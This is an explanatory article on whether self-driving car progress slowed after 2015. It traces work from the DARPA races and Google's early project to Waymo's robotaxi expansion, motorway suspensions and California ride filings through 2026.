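# Has self-driving car progress slowed since 2015?

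## What does the claim of a slowdown say?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose sensors and software do some or all of the work of a human driver. It is driverless if nobody in the car is able to take over, and a driverless car that the public can hail is a robotaxi. Engineers have experimented with self-driving cars since the 1930s, but today's industry grew out of races for robot cars held between 2004 and 2007 by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Members of Stanford's racing team went to Google in 2009 and started the project that became Waymo, now a sister company of Google. According to *Why the Self-Driving Car Craze Slowed Down*, The Dispatch's short 2024 history of the field, Waymo claims the first fully driverless ride on public roads, in 2015, and became the first company to offer driverless rides to the public in October 2020.

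Many people hold that self-driving cars improved fast from about 2008 to 2015 and have improved slowly since. A defender of this view could argue that the cars went from a closed course to public streets within seven years, and that the machine learning behind them was improving so quickly that nearly every large carmaker expected wide use by 2020. Seven years later, investors had put about $100 billion into the industry, but hardly anyone could hail a driverless car. On this view, the cars had mastered the common situations early, but a few percent of driving conditions remained, each rare and harder to master than the last.

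There is good evidence that some of the early gains were fast. Waymo (2019) recalled that its error rate in recognising pedestrians fell about a hundredfold soon after deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on examples, took off in 2012 and 2013. This is the company's own figure for one component, and it does not mean the cars became a hundred times better at driving. Nobody disputes that this period was a good one, but the claim of a slowdown is about the years that followed. It combines three statements that need separate evidence: that the cars' abilities grew more slowly after 2015, that the number in public use stayed almost flat, and that only the last few percent of driving conditions remain to be solved.

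### Ability, deployment and the last few percent

Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, who ran Starsky Robotics, a self-driving truck company that closed in 2020, made an unusually plain statement about the technology's ability in his farewell essay, *The End of Starsky Robotics* (2020). He recalled that in 2015 machine learning seemed to have gone in a few years from recognising cats to more or less driving. By 2020, he wrote, the consensus put self-driving cars at least ten years away. He complained of "exponential increases in the cost to improve AI systems", in a passage reprinted in Mind Matters' *Star self-driving truck firm shuts; AI not safe enough soon enough* (2020).

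That complaint is about cost, and progress can become more expensive without slowing down. If each improvement costs twice as much as the last and firms double their budgets each time, the pace stays the same. Anthony Levandowski, a cofounder of Google's project, was also talking about money when he told Bloomberg in 2022 that hardly any industry had spent so much on research and delivered so little, as Landymore reported in *Godfather of Self-Driving Cars Says the Tech Is Going Nowhere*. Both men may be right about the return on investment, but it doesn't follow that the cars of 2020 were improving more slowly than the cars of 2014.

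A later version of the statement about ability appears in SlashGear's 2024 article *Autonomous Driving Has Hit A Troubling Plateau*. In it, Laine Mears, an engineer at Clemson University, described a technology stuck at lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, with the recognition of traffic lights, people and animals "still in the early stages". This fairly describes many cars that private buyers could get, but not the robotaxis that were already carrying passengers through San Francisco without a driver.

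The claim about deployment needs less interpretation. Vance (2022), in *Humans are very reliable agents*, observed that Google's project still had no large-scale deployment thirteen years after it started, and that self-driving cars seemed "stuck in perpetual beta mode". As late as 2025, some participants in online debates about AI went further and claimed that deployment was roughly where it had been five or even ten years before. Waymo had around 600 cars in 2020 and about 2,000 in its commercial fleet in August 2025, while the United States has some 280 million registered vehicles. Waymo's share of all vehicles therefore rose from 0.0002% to 0.0007%, and both figures are negligible to anyone asking whether human drivers are being replaced. But the fleet itself more than tripled in five years. No member of the public could hail a driverless car in 2015, so the ten-year comparison is wrong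 on any reading except the share of all vehicles.

Another version of the claim is that the last part of the problem is disproportionately hard. Nick Rogers, head of engineering at Jaguar Land Rover, made an early form of this argument in 2019 in Autocar Professional's *Sensing the path ahead for autonomous cars*. He said the industry could get 80% of the way "very, very quickly", but a car in charge of itself must have no accidents, and that would take longer. In March 2023, Neil Sipe wrote in The Conversation that the technology was about 80% developed and that the last 20% was increasingly difficult. He listed weather, wildlife on the road and highway construction among the unsolved cases. Steven Novella wrote in the New England Skeptical Society's *Update on Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that the last 5% of capability had turned out to be about as hard as the first 95%.

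None of the three gave a method, and Sipe did not say where his estimate came from. It is also unclear what the eighty percent is a share of. It can hardly be the situations that a car meets on an ordinary trip, because a car that failed in one out of five could not have crossed San Francisco empty, as Waymo's and Cruise's cars were doing when Sipe wrote. If it is the engineering work, nobody knew the total. The figures are best read as a claim that the easy part came first, which is plausible. Whether rare conditions must take so long depends on how failures are distributed, which cannot be determined from a percentage of this kind.

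### One drive, and the words for it

A single trip is enough to explain most of the field's vocabulary. Suppose a woman wants to get from her house to a railway station across town on a rainy evening, and a road crew has coned off one lane of her route.

When she switches on driver assistance in her own car, the software steers, brakes and keeps its distance while she watches the road, and she takes the wheel at the cones. SAE International, the automotive industry's standards body, calls this Level 2 on a scale it published in 2014. The scale runs from Level 0, where the human does everything, to Level 5, a car that could drive itself anywhere in any conditions. Product names don't reliably indicate the level. Around 2021 Tesla was testing a feature called "Full Self-Driving" with its customers, and ITPro's *Have driverless cars stalled?* reports that Tesla's filings with California's Department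 of Motor Vehicles described it as a Level 2 system under human supervision.

A robotaxi on the same route works at Level 4. She sits in the back, and nobody in the car needs to know how to drive. But the taxi comes only if the whole trip is within its operating domain, meaning the places, roads, speeds, hours and weather in which the company allows the system to drive itself. If the station is one street outside the boundary, or the rain turns to snow and the company has not approved snow, she gets no ride. Within those limits a Level 4 car never needs a driver, so popular summaries, such as the one in The Conversation, are misleading when they say it drives itself "most of the time".

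Before a company takes the driver out, it tests the car on the street with a safety driver, a trained person at the wheel who takes over when needed. A disengagement occurs when the safety driver takes control or the software detects a fault and hands back control. Dividing the automated miles by the disengagements in the same period gives miles per disengagement, a rough measure of how far the system drives on its own.

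A robotaxi without a safety driver still encounters lanes that a work crew has closed with cones. It may stop and send a question to a staff member in an operations centre, who looks at the camera feeds and answers which lane is closed or suggests a path. The software still does the driving, so this is remote assistance rather than remote control, in which a distant human steers.

Remote assistance has changed what people mean by "self-driving". The roboticist Rodney Brooks, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), says that around 2018 the term meant a car that went where its passenger told it to go with no further human input. He says it now means a car with nobody in the driver's seat, although in every deployment so far people may be monitoring the car remotely and occasionally sending it inputs. Under the older definition, no company had put a self-driving car into service by early 2025. A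 comparison of 2015 with today needs to use the same definition for both dates.

The SAE levels do not solve this problem, because they classify systems by who must do what, not by how well the system does it. In the NESS post, Novella argues that the difference between Level 2 and Level 3, where the human may stop paying attention, is often legal. The manufacturer is responsible for what the car does at Level 3, so a cautious manufacturer may leave a much better system at Level 2 for years, and the label would not show the progress.

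### Four things that can grow

"Progress" in this field could mean a wider range of conditions, fewer failures per mile, more places served or more rides given.

Self-driving cars can come to handle a wider range of conditions without serving a much larger area. Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, at first had approval to run in San Francisco only at night, and later in the daytime too. Waymo sent cars to Florida for the wet season of 2019, after reports that they drove badly in heavy rain, but such testing doesn't add to passenger counts.

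Failures per mile is the measure closest to what people mean when they call a driver good, but the same progress can look slower or faster depending on whether it is written as failures per mile or miles per failure. When Novella visited Google around 2015, staff said proudly that they had switched from counting interventions per mile to counting miles per intervention. If a car improves tenfold twice, its interventions fall from 1 per mile to 0.1 and then to 0.01, so the second improvement looks a tenth as large as the first. In miles per intervention, the same car goes from 1 to 10 to 100, and the second improvement looks ten times as large as the first. The measure also depends on the conditions the cars drive in, so a company that starts driving in the rain may see its failures per mile rise even as its cars become more capable.

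People can disagree about which cities have a self-driving ride service. The AI researcher Paul Christiano bet in 2016, at even odds, that such services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He lost, and in *Self-driving car bets* (Christiano, 2023) he named Phoenix in 2022 as the first deployment that might have qualified. A reader then offered a list of cities where Cruise was operating or had announced plans. Another objected that San Francisco hardly counted, because both companies operating there had waiting lists and Cruise served many of its users only between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., in half of the city.

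The number of rides depends on the number of cars, which depends on money, permits and factories as well as software. A company that buys ten times as many cars for the same streets may give ten times as many rides with no change in what the cars can do.

One measure of progress can therefore advance for long stretches while the others stand still. By Seltz-Axmacher's account, his company, Starsky, spent the time from September 2017 until its unmanned run in June 2019 mostly documenting the system, building a safety backup, testing the trucks until they failed, and fixing the failures. A count of places served or trips sold would have shown none of that work. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* similarly describes the whole industry as far behind schedule "despite astounding progress", since by then Waymo's and Cruise's cars had covered millions of miles with nobody at the wheel. Jack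 Stilgoe of University College London, who talked to ITPro, would ask where and in what form driverless cars will arrive, rather than when.

### Where the window ends

The claim compares two equally long periods, 2008–2015 and 2015–2022. The dividing year is close to the height of the industry's promises; Scientific American placed the peak of the hyperbole at about 2016. Anyone who divides the record at 2015 will compare the later years with what companies had promised, and those years will look poor even if the cars kept improving at the same rate as before.

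The closing year matters more, because a window that closes in 2022 covers most of the testing but very little of the spread of public service. Late 2022 was a low point. In October, Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding their joint venture Argo AI, and *Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere* (Chafkin, 2022) argued in Bloomberg Businessweek that the industry's $100 billion had produced little progress. Robotaxis had only just begun to reach the public outside Phoenix. Paid service in San Francisco first won approval in June 2022, and Cruise started in Austin and a Phoenix suburb that December. Within a year, the journalist Timothy B. Lee disputed the pessimism of 2022 in Understanding AI's *The death of self-driving cars is greatly exaggerated*, and by September 2024 Waymo had opened its service to riders across San Francisco.

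A window that runs to late 2026 includes the years when robotaxis spread to more cities. It also lasts eleven years, compared with seven, so a fair comparison has to use gains per year. A late end date can make progress look better as easily as an early one can make it look worse. In September 2022 Cruise had 100 robotaxis in San Francisco and plans for 5,000, but in December 2024 General Motors gave up the business. There is also no reason to expect equal gains in equal periods. The NESS (2021) describes a technology that improves by multiples and obstacles that also grow by multiples, and the net effect is hard to extrapolate.

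The choice of end date matters most for the number of places served and rides given, which were both close to zero until 2020. For the range of conditions the cars can handle and their failures per mile, the comparison has to start from what the cars could do at the beginning of the first period.

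## What did driverless cars learn to do between 2008 and 2015?

### The starting point in 2007

The best evidence of what self-driving cars could do just before 2008 comes from the Urban Challenge, the last of DARPA's three races, held on 3 November 2007 at a former air base in Victorville, California. The first two races were held in the desert, on courses with no moving obstacles. *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009) reports that the best vehicle in 2004 covered 7.4 miles of a 142-mile course, and that five vehicles finished a similar race in 2005. In Victorville, the self-driving cars had to share the streets with other cars and follow California's driving rules. They had to merge, park, take their turn at four-way stops and find another route when a road was blocked.

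According to DARPA, 89 teams applied, 35 reached the eight days of qualifying tests and 11 started the final. Professional drivers in thirty Ford Tauruses provided extra traffic. Each team received a digital map of the roads two days before the race and its list of checkpoints five minutes before it started. The robots could drive at up to 30 mph, but the winner, a Chevrolet Tahoe called Boss from Carnegie Mellon University, averaged 14 mph, according to Electronic Design.

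Six of the 11 vehicles completed the 52-mile course, but three of them needed some human help. The Register (2007) reported that the same three missed the six-hour limit. Even the three best cars made mistakes. Boss's software twice treated a clear road as blocked and turned the car round, so it drove two extra miles. Junior, the Stanford Volkswagen that came second, kept repeating a loop in one part of the course, and the third-placed car drove partly off the road after a satellite-positioning error. Officials had removed almost half the vehicles by mid-morning and stopped one truck moments before it entered a building.

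DARPA had also left out much of what makes city driving hard, including pedestrians, cyclists, traffic lights and bumper-to-bumper queues. A chase vehicle with an emergency stop followed every robot, and officials could pause any of them. Junior's builders wrote that the car almost never used its routines for getting unstuck, largely because the organisers kept pausing it when it faced a traffic jam (Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues, 2008, *Junior*).

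Even so, three cars with nobody inside had already driven 52 miles among other moving vehicles without human help before 2008. Engineers still had to make cars drive reliably on streets that nobody had cleared of people.

### From ten routes to one passenger

In early 2009, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, gave their new project the goal of driving ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without human intervention. Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020) dates the first completed route to December 2009 and the last to mid-2010. In Waymo's *EmTech Digital Recap*, Dmitri Dolgov, who had worked on Junior and later became Waymo's chief technology officer, recalled a second goal of driving 100,000 miles autonomously. He said the team had picked the ten routes to include suburbs, freeways and dense city streets, and reached both goals in a little under two years.

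The public first heard of the project in October 2010, when Google announced in a blog post, reprinted by Metasurfing (2010), that its cars had covered more than 140,000 miles with trained operators aboard. They had driven from the company's headquarters to Hollywood Boulevard, down the hairpin bends of Lombard Street in San Francisco and around Lake Tahoe. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2010), whose former researcher Chris Urmson had moved to Google, reported that the cars had driven more than 1,000 miles without human intervention and the rest with "only the slightest human help". The 1,000 miles are presumably the ten routes. Neither announcement gives the number of times the operators took over in the remaining 139,000 miles.

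Google's cars had driven on some city streets by 2010, including Lombard Street and Hollywood Boulevard. The usual account dates Google's move from motorways to city streets to 2012, which is when Marr, a business consultant, says city testing began. That change is better understood as a move from selected city streets to regular testing in cities. Marr says the company had announced a total of 300,000 miles by then. The total had passed a million miles by the end of 2015. These totals measure how much testing Google did, not how well the cars drove.

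Steve Mahan, a legally blind man from California, rode in Google's cars at three stages of the project. The engineer Nathaniel Fairfield described the rides in Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016). In 2012 Mahan sat in the driver's seat of a Prius on public roads, with Fairfield aboard as test driver and a police escort. In 2014 he rode in a closed parking lot. On 20 October 2015 he rode alone through everyday traffic in Austin, Texas, with no test driver or police escort.

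The car on that third ride was a Firefly, a small prototype with no steering wheel or pedals and, according to Waymo (2020), a top speed of 25 mph. It took Mahan from a park to a doctor's office. On the way it handled four-way stops, a school bus and a pedestrian with a pushchair, turned left across oncoming traffic, and moved over for other vehicles on narrow streets. The race in Victorville had also included four-way stops and left turns across traffic, but it had no people on the street and no passenger whose safety depended on the software.

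Google did not announce the ride at the time. KERA News' *Ghost Ride* (2016) reported it almost fourteen months later, when the project became Waymo. So the details come from the company, which chose the day and street for the ride and when to publicize it.

### How the cars worked

The most detailed descriptions of this generation of cars come from Stanford rather than Google. They are a reasonable guide to both, since Sebastian Thrun led the Stanford team and then Google's project. His Stanford laboratory kept improving Junior after the race. *Towards Fully Autonomous Driving* (Levinson, Askeland and colleagues, 2011) describes the additions, so readers can compare the same car at two dates.

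The work began with a map, which in 2007 was DARPA's file of lanes, stop signs and parking spaces. Teams could correct it by hand from an aerial photograph, but the rules forbade them to drive the course beforehand. No such rule applied on public roads, so the Stanford team first drove each street with a laser scanner and recorded how brightly each patch of ground reflected infrared light. Google prepared its routes in a similar way, and The Next Web's *Google has self-driving cars… Self-driving cars!* (2010) reported that it collected its map data with manually driven vehicles. Levinson and Thrun's *Robust Vehicle Localization in Urban Environments Using Probabilistic Maps* then improved such maps by combining several passes over the same street. Their software gave more weight to patches that looked the same each time, so a parked car that had since left caused less error.

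The car next had to find its position on the map. Junior's satellite and motion sensors were usually accurate to within a metre, which is not enough to stay in a lane. In 2007 the car therefore used lasers to pick out the bright lane paint and the kerbs, and shifted its estimated position sideways until they matched the map. During the race this correction was often a metre or more, and without it the car would frequently have crossed the centre line. By 2011, with a laser map recorded in advance, the sideways error was typically below 10 centimetres.

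A scanner on the car's roof spun 64 laser beams and measured the distance to whatever they hit. The 2007 software detected moving vehicles by comparing two scans taken a moment apart and finding obstacles where there had been empty space. It then tried many rectangles of different sizes and speeds, kept the ones that fitted the next scans, and usually had a reliable track after three sightings. It estimated how large an object was and where it was going but not what kind of object it was, which was enough because every moving object on the course was a vehicle.

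To drive on an ordinary street, a car has to tell other cars, cyclists and pedestrians apart. By 2011 Junior did this with classifiers, programs trained on examples, that used an object's shape and motion. They were right about 98% of the time when the software had correctly separated the object from its surroundings. But when a pedestrian pressed the button at a crossing, the software merged the person with the pole and failed to recognise the person. This is a serious mistake in a common situation, and the 98% figure doesn't include it. Google's later gains from deep learning were also in recognising pedestrians.

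Cars also learned to read traffic lights, again by relying on the map. Engineers recorded the position of every light beforehand. As the car approached, its software searched only the small part of the camera image where the light should be and combined evidence from successive frames to identify the colour. Levinson and colleagues say this let their car get through junctions with traffic lights in real traffic for the first time. However, the car could not handle a light missing from the map.

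Prediction was the simplest part. Boss's software assumed that another vehicle would keep moving as it was for the next moment or so, and would follow the road after that. But a car at a junction might turn left or right or go straight on, and its choice might depend on what Boss did. Urmson, who had led Boss's development, later told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the team had handled much of this in "relatively naive ways", which worked well enough for the race.

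Finally, a planner had to choose the route, the manoeuvre and the exact path. For the route, Junior calculated the expected cost of reaching the next checkpoint from every place x on the map:

V(x) = min over u of [c(x, u) + Σ p(y | x, u) · V(y)]

Here u is an action such as driving on or changing lane, c is its cost, mostly in time, and p is the probability that it takes the car to place y. The sum runs over all the places where the car might end up. The probabilities matter because a lane change can fail if another car is in the way. Junior might put the chance of success at any one spot as low as 10%. With ten independent opportunities before a turn, its chance of changing lane in time would rise to about 65%. The formula therefore makes the car move over early.

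The cars chose manoeuvres using rules that engineers had written by hand. Junior had 13 possible states, including driving forward, waiting at a stop sign, making a U-turn and escaping from a jam, with rules for switching between them. Boss's rules were similar. If it stopped at a junction and no other vehicle moved for ten seconds, the rules treated it as having the right of way, and it went ahead at no more than 5 mph.

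To choose the exact path, the software generated many short trajectories and picked the one that scored best under a formula. By 2011 Junior was comparing thousands each second, and its formula penalised sudden changes in acceleration, which made the ride smoother. Engineers still wrote the formula and set the weight of each term. Some parts of these cars had learned from data even before 2007. In *Sebastian Thrun*, another interview by Fridman, Thrun said that the Stanford car that won the 2005 race had learned its speed control by copying human drivers. But people had written the rules for most decisions in traffic.

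The basic design therefore existed in 2007. Over the next eight years engineers added laser-recorded maps, recognition of pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights, and smoother paths. For the Firefly they also added backup systems, which Waymo (2017) credits with making a ride without human backup possible. These additions were large, because a car could not have driven legally or safely through a city without them. But the car needed a map of each new street before it could drive there on its own.

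### A demonstration and a repeatable skill

The range of things driverless cars had done at least once grew quickly. Less than three years after the race in Victorville, Google's cars had finished 1,000 miles of selected public roads without intervention. But a successful run is only weak evidence that a car rarely fails, particularly if the team can try again.

If a car needs human help once every 100 miles on average, and the failures come at random, it has about a 37% chance of finishing a 100-mile route without help. Its team would need about 27 attempts on average to finish all ten routes, while a team whose car needed help a tenth as often would need about 11. Either team could then report completing the same 1,000 miles. Waymo gives the dates on which Google finished its first and last routes, but not the number of attempts. Engineers could also fix whatever had gone wrong on a route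 before driving it again, which would make success on that route more likely without necessarily helping on the next one.

A short drive can hide a fault. Thrun told Fridman that his 2005 race car broke down about every 30 miles for a time, so someone who watched it for 20 miles could have seen a perfect drive. The team took a long time to find the cause. Two computer clocks sometimes disagreed, and when they did, time appeared to run backwards and the software failed.

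Urmson similarly said that cars in the 2007 Urban Challenge had to work for 60 miles, while the industry now wanted cars for commercial service that would drive half a million, about 8,000 times as far. The skills needed for the first mile may be much the same, but a fault that occurs once in 10,000 miles would probably not appear in the race and would occur about 50 times in half a million miles.

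The safety drivers make the early record still harder to interpret. When these competent operators took over from Google's software, no crash followed. Robohub's *Google' self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010) noted that the only accident so far had been another driver running into a stopped Google car. This is good evidence that the cars were safe with their operators, but little evidence of what they would have done alone.

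In 2011 Levinson and colleagues at Stanford wrote that their car, Junior, had driven hundreds of miles by itself in sun, rain and darkness, but needed a safety driver at all times and could not drive for hours without occasionally being switched to manual control. They also wrote that no self-driving car had shown anything close to a human's ability to get through construction zones and accident sites. In 2010, after his cars had finished the ten routes, Thrun said that deployment was more than eight years away.

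No public figures show how fast the failure rate of Google's cars fell in these years. Nevada issued the first state licence for testing in May 2012, and California followed in September 2014, according to Carscoops. Google's first report on disengagements in California starts that autumn. Before then, outsiders had only mileage totals, videos and the company's own statements. The cars very probably did become more reliable, since Google later sent a blind man out alone in one, which it would hardly have done with its 2010 car. But nobody outside the company can say whether they improved faster from 2009 to 2014 than afterwards, and that comparison is needed to support a claim that progress later slowed.

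The milestones before 2015 were also unevenly spaced. The move from a closed air base to the ten routes took less than three years. The next comparable step, from a trained operator in the car to a single passenger without one, took another five. The second step probably took longer because it required existing abilities to fail much less often, whereas the first required new ones, and the public could not see the work on reliability. Judging progress only by such firsts would date the slowdown to 2010, in the middle of the period people remember as fast.

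Mahan's ride in Austin was stronger evidence than the ten routes, because no operator could correct a mistake. But it was a single ride on a sunny morning, in a car limited to 25 mph. Google remained cautious, although Fairfield wrote that by the time of the ride he had been confident the technology could handle "even the most challenging situations". In the months after the ride, Google's fleet drove another million miles in four states with test drivers at the wheel. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public five years after the ride.

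## What have driverless cars learned to do since 2015?

### From a quiet suburb to a crowded city

After Steve Mahan's ride in Austin, Waymo had to make such rides routine. In 2017 it began sending minivans with nobody in the driver's seat around the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. These suburbs were among the easiest places in urban America to start, with wide, straight streets, few pedestrians and little rain. The tests still expanded the operating domain, because the minivans drove regularly, rather than on one chosen morning, and at ordinary suburban speeds, whereas Mahan's Firefly could not go faster than 25 mph.

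Waymo tested for three more years, partly with a small group of selected riders, before it opened the driverless service near Phoenix to the public in October 2020. The streets were much the same as in 2017, but now the passengers chose the trips. In 2010 Google had picked its own routes and could retry them, but a company that sells rides has to find somewhere to stop near any address in the area and succeed the first time.

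This takes a much lower failure rate. A car that gets stuck once every 100 miles on average has about a 5% chance of getting stuck on a five-mile trip, so a service that gave 1,000 such trips a day would strand about 50 passengers daily. Waymo could hardly have run a public service with such a car, so its cars had presumably become much more reliable on those streets, at least with help from remote staff.

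San Francisco was a harder place to drive. Waymo and Cruise were running cars there without safety drivers in 2022, and in August 2023 California's regulator allowed both companies to sell driverless rides across the city at any hour. The city has steep hills, fog, trams, many cyclists and delivery vans that block whole lanes. To get past a double-parked van, a car may have to move into the oncoming lane and judge whether the approaching driver will let it through. In 2007 Boss's software assumed that other vehicles would keep moving as they were, which would work poorly on such a street. Driving in San Francisco therefore required new abilities, mainly in predicting what other people would do, as well as fewer failures.

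General Motors later closed Cruise, so most of the American record after 2023 is Waymo's.

### Motorways, airports and bad weather

Waymo began running robotaxis on California's motorways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, though Google's cars had driven on them with operators aboard by 2010. Motorways have no pedestrians, traffic lights or oncoming cars, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a fatal crash. On a city street, a car whose software can't handle a situation can usually stop and wait for remote assistance. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 65 mph needs almost seven times as much road to brake as one at 25 mph, and its software has to recognise hazards from much further away.

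By the autumn of 2026, Waymo's passengers could use motorways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Kelety's (2026) Associated Press report, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways after several entered a construction zone. Waymo had added those motorways to its operating domain in 2025, and it did not know how long the ban would last. It suspended motorway rides in its other markets too, having already stopped them once from May to late July.

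Whether a driverless car can serve an airport depends more on the airport owner's permission than on driving skill, though the car must still find a gap at a crowded kerb and leave quickly. Waymo was already serving Phoenix's airport when San José and San Francisco gave it permits in 2025. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox started serving Las Vegas's airport on 5 September 2026, with pickup points near the baggage carousels, according to Clubic's *Waymo débarque à Las Vegas avec ses taxis sans conducteur*.

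Rain and snow are the newest conditions for driverless cars, and the evidence that the cars can handle them is weaker. Waymo expanded to more of Florida and Texas in 2026, so it can evidently carry passengers in rainy cities. But storms there can flood a street within minutes, and in May 2026 Waymo paused service in Texas and Georgia because its cars were driving into flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

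Denver is the first city on Waymo's list where drivers expect regular snow. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo began opening its service to the public there, and in San Diego and Tampa, at the start of September 2026. A September opening doesn't show that the cars can carry passengers through a snowstorm. Waymo doesn't plan to reach Toronto, which has much longer winters than most of its present cities, until 2028, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

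Waymo took about two years to go from Mahan's ride to regular driverless tests, three more to open to the public, and about two more to drive without anyone at the wheel in San Francisco. Motorway service followed roughly two years after California approved paid driverless rides throughout that city. If progress had been slowing throughout, one might expect the intervals to have grown longer, but they did not. However, the steps were not equally large, and Waymo could spend far more on the later ones, so the dates alone do not show how fast the cars improved.

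### How large the service became

Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024. By March 2026, it was giving 500,000 a week across ten American cities. That tenfold rise in 22 months is equivalent to doubling about every six and a half months.

Waymo's percentage growth seems to have slowed. Sacra, which publishes research for investors, estimates that Waymo gave about 200,000 paid rides a week in early 2025 and 450,000 in December 2025. If these estimates are roughly right, weekly rides quadrupled to 200,000 in the first nine months or so, then took most of a year to double again. Waymo added roughly 15,000 to 25,000 weekly rides each month throughout, which looks more like a straight line than an upward curve.

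Waymo's later national figures are vague. In December 2026, Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) still gave the number of rides only as more than 500,000 a week. If Waymo had kept growing after March at its average pace of the previous two years, it would have been giving about 1.3 million rides a week by then. Waymo was raising money and would probably have announced passing a million, so its growth had very likely slowed.

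The fleet grew too. Waymo had about 2,000 cars in August 2025 and 4,000 in October 2026, and DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported that it wanted 20,000 by the end of 2027. On 1 September 2026 Bloomberg published a breakdown by city, which Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month*, reproduced:

| Area | Cars | Service area (square miles) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 330 |
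| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 120 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | 350 |
| Austin | over 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 100 |
| Miami | over 200 | 100 |
| Nashville | over 100 | 60 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 |
| Orlando | over 50 | 60 |
| Houston | over 50 | 50 |
| San Antonio | dozens | over 60 |
| Denver | dozens | 60 |
| San Diego | dozens | 50 |
| Tampa | dozens | 50 |

About two thirds of the cars were in three areas, and most of the newer cities had fewer than a hundred each. The service areas add up to about 1,600 square miles. In Dallas, for example, Waymo serves about 50 square miles of a very large urban region with about a hundred cars.

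The table also explains most of the confusion about how many cities Waymo serves. Herger writes of 13 metropolitan areas, but his table has 14 rows, and he notes that counting San José separately from San Francisco brings the total to 15. Compton gave 14 in the same week. Two weeks later Waymo opened in Las Vegas, which Clubic counted as its fifteenth city and Herger (2026), in *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*, as its sixteenth metropolitan area. Counts had already differed in February, when Free Malaysia Today's *Waymo raises US$16bil to fuel global robotaxi expansion* (2026) gave both ten cities and six metropolitan areas.

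By the most useful count, which treats San Francisco and San José as one place, Waymo served 15 metropolitan areas at the end of October 2026, up from six in February. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, gives that figure and lists 15 more American cities as next, and Infobae still gave the same figure in December. Waymo had said in February that its new funding would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities during 2026, so its nine additions fell well short of its plan.

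A city can also be on the list before most of its residents can get a ride. Waymo announced that it was opening Las Vegas to the general public, but CNA's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas* reported that the service started with a few dozen cars and would take riders by invitation. *Waymo launches driverless taxi service in Las Vegas*, from the local television station KTNV, added that passengers needed an invitation code.

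### California's uneven year

California requires robotaxi companies to report their rides and mileage to its Public Utilities Commission, so the state's figures are more detailed than Waymo's national announcements. Hubbard (2026) analysed the filings for the third quarter of 2026 in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week. September was its busiest month there so far, with 50% more rides than in September 2025.

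Over the whole quarter, from July to September, Waymo gave 4.08 million rides, 3% fewer than in the previous three months. Weekly rides fell from a peak of about 330,000 in April to 315,000 in June, and averaged 288,000 in July and August before the September record. Hubbard notes that the dip coincided with the suspension of motorway rides, which Waymo began to restore only at the end of July. September's weekly figure was just 8% above April's.

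Someone could therefore use the same filings to argue that Waymo was booming or that it had stalled. Hubbard thinks comparing the two Septembers is fairest, because protests in Los Angeles had reduced ridership in the summer of 2025 and made later growth look better than it was. Growth of 50% a year is fast for a transport business, but it means doubling about every 20 months, roughly a third of the national pace between 2024 and early 2026. The national count includes new cities, while most of California's rides probably come from markets Waymo had already served for some time. But California had more than half of Waymo's cars, so a slowdown there has a large effect on the national total.

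Herger estimated 1.4 million rides a month in the Bay Area alone and guessed that the whole country might reach 4 million, but according to the filings, all of California averaged less than 1.3 million a month in July and August. If cars elsewhere gave as many rides each as California's cars did in September, Waymo's national total would be around 640,000 a week, or about 2.8 million a month. The real number is probably lower, because a new service with a small area offers fewer useful trips.

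The cars drove 18% further over the quarter, although the number of rides fell slightly. They covered 33.3 million miles in California, 47.9% of them without a rider, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Some empty driving is unavoidable because a taxi has to travel between passengers, but miles with no ride assigned rose by half in three months. The share of miles with a passenger had earlier climbed from 45% to about 58%, and the fall to 52% reversed about half of that gain.

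But the average ride was longer, at 4.25 miles instead of 3.93. Multiplying rides by average length gives about 17.3 million passenger miles, up from about 16.5 million in the second quarter. By this measure, Waymo's useful output rose by about 5%, while its rides fell by 3% and its total mileage rose by 18%.

Hubbard suggests three explanations for the empty miles, all of which could be true. Waymo may have added cars faster than it found customers, prepared new areas, or spread its cars inefficiently while motorway access was only partly back. Preparing new areas would fit the larger territory in the filing, which lists 6,298 census tracts (small districts the government uses to count people), up from 1,796. But Waymo planned to expand gradually within the area where it had permission. The published filings omit the number of rides in each tract, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the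 new area had any service.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese companies

When Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car, so the cars were not driverless in the sense that Waymo's were. By September 2026, according to KTNV, Tesla had launched driverless cars in Texas and Florida but not yet in Nevada. Any figure for Tesla's robotaxis should separate cars with an employee aboard from those without one, because the two show quite different abilities.

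Tesla has also begun using the Cybercab, a two-seater designed without a steering wheel or pedals. Clubic reported in September 2026 that a few dozen were on the road, and that the programme's chief engineer, Eric Early, spoke of 2,500 by 2027. Tesla has missed many such targets, so the number already on the road is better evidence of progress. Federal regulators opened an investigation one day after the car's launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

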